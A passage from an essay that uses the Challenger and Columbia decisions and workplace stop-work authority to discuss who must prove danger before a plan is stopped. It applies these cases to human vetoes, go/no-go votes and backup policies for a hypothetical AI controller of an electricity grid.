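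A written temperature limit didn't settle the matter. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, answered that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that "asinine", because so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours of extreme cold. The average hid the cold joints, much as the grid's total for unserved energy hides Mill Lane.

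George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol could therefore veto the launch without giving a number. Its managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing, with photographs and a sketch of the joint, until they saw they were getting nowhere. A senior manager then asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended a launch. All seven people on board died the next day. The commission concluded that a joint in the right-hand booster had failed.

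### Who had to prove what

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the seals held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

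Thiokol could not have proved that the seals would work at 26°F either, so a rule requiring proof of safety would have stopped the launch that a rule requiring proof of danger allowed on the same evidence. On the grid, a 3% chance of a bad plan would likewise not be proof of harm, but it would justify stopping any plan that might kill a resident.

Some participants deny that the burden of proof changed. One Thiokol engineer said that the call felt like an ordinary review of the shuttle's readiness. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) acknowledge this dispute but argue that NASA's decision is hard to understand unless officials assumed that the flight would succeed if nobody could show that it would fail.

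Robison and colleagues also respond to Edward Tufte, a writer on chart design, who claimed that a single graph of O-ring damage against temperature would have prevented the launch. They say the engineers had asked for the launch temperatures and never received them. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the general point is a good one. An objector may have no numbers because nobody collected them, and requiring numbers then favours whoever decided not to collect them.

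The objection also didn't get far up the organisation. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he didn't report it to the shuttle programme's manager because the launch broke none of the formal launch criteria. The director of his NASA centre heard at five in the morning only that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had resolved it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who made the final decision would have launched if they had known all the facts. Hindsight may have influenced that judgment, but a rule that sent every unresolved objection to those officials would at least have given them the chance to consider this one.

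A second reader might not have helped, since Hardy consulted several of his own advisers during Thiokol's private discussion and none disagreed with him. Delaying the launch by a day might have helped more, because forecasters expected the severe cold to last about 11 hours.

### Vaughan's reading

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that people had followed NASA's rules. When she began studying the records, she had expected to find something like the simplest explanation, that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule overruled engineers who knew better. After earlier flights, engineers and managers had repeatedly found damage to the O-rings, analysed it and agreed that it was an acceptable risk. Each safe return then made it easier to accept more damage. Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. Her book made the phrase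 popular, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

Vaughan found that some of the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had helped to write the earlier risk assessments. The same group had once got another launch delayed by two months, so NASA did sometimes listen to them. She also found that 15 working engineers took part in the teleconference, but that the commission called as witnesses only the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer in the room at Thiokol spoke in favour of launching.

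Critics answer that an organisation that put safety first would have listened to the two engineers who knew most about the seals. Boisjoly complained that Vaughan made the participants sound like puppets. But the two accounts overlap, because the commission also found that NASA and Thiokol managers failed to recognise the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

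If the simple account is right, better managers might have stopped the launch, but Vaughan's account implies that decent people applying the same rules could make the same mistake again. There is some evidence that they did. Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* describes how cameras recorded foam striking the shuttle *Columbia* at its launch in 2003. This time, worried engineers asked for detailed images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, which they would have needed to justify their concern. Managers refused and concluded, without adequate data, that the damage needed only a repair after landing, and *Columbia* broke up on its return.

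Both disasters are famous because the objectors were right, so the grid's operators can't use them to estimate how often worried engineers are wrong, or how many false vetoes to expect.

### Stop-work authority

Some industries already let workers stop a job without proving that it is dangerous. Sallman and Engler (2022), in *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives*, a guide from the United Steelworkers union, define *stop-work authority* as a right to halt unsafe work until someone has thoroughly investigated the potential hazard and dealt with it. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents employers, similarly tells workers in its *Stop Work Authority* to stop if they "think" conditions are unsafe.

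*Sounding off to stop the hurt* (Routh, 2016) describes how Anthony Gonzales and his crew were about to weld at a plant in West Texas when they smelled gas. Monitors confirmed a leak three to four feet away. The plant's staff covered it with a wet blanket and declared it safe, but Gonzales refused to let his crew start. His objection was easier to defend than a reader's unease about a street because he could name the hazard, but he didn't have to prove that the blanket would fail.

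There is little good evidence on how often workers use this authority. IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect* describes a safety manager who had introduced it at a construction company about ten years earlier and couldn't recall anyone stopping work. Workers had told him about safety conversations with each other, so they may have fixed problems without a formal stop. They may also have been reluctant to stop work.

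Workers have reasons to hesitate before stopping work. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation. According to ISHN's *The stop work authority approach*, workers may also defer to a more experienced colleague, doubt that they have the authority, or assume that someone else will act. Focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry suggested that whether workers stop a job depends on the circumstances as well as their willingness.

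The power to stop a plan without stating a reason adds little safety if people are afraid to use it. If the grid's reader acted on unease only one time in four, they would stop about 1.5 bad plans a year instead of six. Reading every plan would still cost £300,000 in time, so it would save money only if a bad plan cost more than about £267,000, up from £117,000.

One useful feature of stop-work authority is that the worker only has to raise the alarm. The employer then has to investigate, as Safety+Health advises. Someone reading a grid plan could also raise an alarm, and an engineer with more time could look for the reason. But a welder who stops work is often protecting their own life, so they have a strong reason to notice danger and speak up. The plan's reader risks nothing if Mill Lane loses power, and may irritate a manager by objecting.

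### A vote before deployment and a backup afterwards

With a verified policy, a reader has no evening plan to stop, so stakeholders have to rely on the go/no-go decisions that Dalrymple proposed for new deployments. They could also limit their approval of a controller to one district or to the summer.

Once the controller is running, a vote is too slow to stop a particular action. If the controller adjusts the grid every four seconds, it will act 21,600 times before stakeholders who need a day to meet can vote on whether to keep it running. Dalrymple's wording covers new deployments and doesn't mention recalling existing ones, so the stakeholders would also need an explicit right to withdraw their approval.

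Dalrymple's design includes a backup policy for faster protection. This policy performs less well than the main one but meets the specification in a wider range of situations. A verifier fast enough to run during operation could trigger the switch to the backup.

The cuts to Mill Lane satisfy the specification, so they wouldn't trigger the switch to the backup, but the operators could let a person trigger it too. The backup would run the grid while somebody investigated, so an objection wouldn't cause a blackout. A day on the backup would cost about £54,000, at £2,000 for each of the 27 plans that the controller replaced. Switching only Mill Lane's district would cost much less.

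The backup's guarantees depend on the same specification and world model, so it could have the same blind spot. If it also cut off Mill Lane every evening, switching to it would not help. But the backup can be a simple, fixed schedule that rarely changes, which a district nurse and several residents could read in full beforehand. Engineers would also have to verify the change from one policy to the other, since abandoning a switching operation halfway could be more dangerous than finishing it.

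### Employees who can refuse

A stakeholder group's vote also takes effect only if somebody carries it out. In *Liberty by Design*, a short book about automated government, Fisher (2025) argues that a committee's decisions have force today because people carry them out, and because a worker can go around a manager to report wrongdoing. If AI systems obey only their user, a committee may not learn that the user has ignored it, and may have no way to stop that user. The grid's stakeholders therefore need a switch they control themselves and their own source of information about what the controller is doing.

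Fisher argues more broadly that institutions behave better than their written rules require because employees can quit, expose abuses or refuse orders. Most soldiers, for example, would refuse to fire on civilians. Leaders know their employees can do these things, so some never give the worst orders. Automation could remove this restraint without anybody changing a law.

An abusive order can be much more likely to meet a refusal when it needs more people to carry it out. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 50 people, each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to block it. The chance that somebody refuses is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If AI replaces all but two of them, the chance falls to about 10%. Real refusals aren't independent, because people watch what their colleagues do, so large groups can also obey together.

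One of Fisher's examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 reported an early-warning system's alert of American missiles as a false alarm. Fisher writes that Petrov refused to launch nuclear weapons, but his job was to report what the system detected. The correct account makes him a better example for plan review, because he distrusted a system's output before he could prove it wrong.

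The Challenger launch decision suggests that Fisher may overestimate how readily people refuse. Boisjoly opposed the launch as strongly as anyone, but he told the Rogers Commission that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide. When a NASA manager asked at the end of the prelaunch call whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

Ammann presumably wants institutions to keep restraints like these as channels of human influence, although her outline of ARIA's work in this area no longer mentions go/no-go decisions. She also says that a proof's value depends on who is willing to act on it. An operator who may refuse to act on a valid proof therefore has some power over the people who wrote the specification, but only while the system needs that operator's cooperation.

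### Unexplained vetoes and prejudice

The freedom to refuse also lets people act in their own interest. Fisher notes that an employee may go easy on a competitor who might hire them later, and that police officers sometimes choose not to enforce a law. An officer can use that discretion to soften the effect of an unjust law or to favour people who look like the officer's friends. If nobody has to give a reason, it is hard to tell which has happened.

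Suppose that half of the good plans for the grid cut power to richer streets and half to poorer ones. A reader objects to 3.5% of the plans for richer streets and 0.5% of those for poorer ones. The overall false-veto rate is the usual 2%, but the reader blocks about 175 good plans that would have cut power to richer streets and only 25 that would have cut it to poorer ones. The reader might sincerely believe that each of the 175 looked wrong.

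Requiring a reason wouldn't reliably prevent this. A prejudiced reader can usually find a respectable one, especially with an AI to help, while a resident who is right to worry may not know how to explain the worry in an engineer's terms. The operators can learn more from the pattern of objections, so they could publish how often each reader objects to plans for different neighbourhoods and investigate a difference as large as 175 to 25. They could also ask for reasons after the plan has stopped, when the reader may be able to find them, as the neonatal nurses eventually did.

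Hiding the street names would prevent some bias, but it would also stop local readers from using what they know about those streets. The operators could instead show the reader the same plan twice, with the names of two streets swapped. A prejudiced reader might object only when the richer street loses power, but so might a nurse who knows that someone there uses a ventilator. Somebody would therefore still have to find out who lives on both streets.
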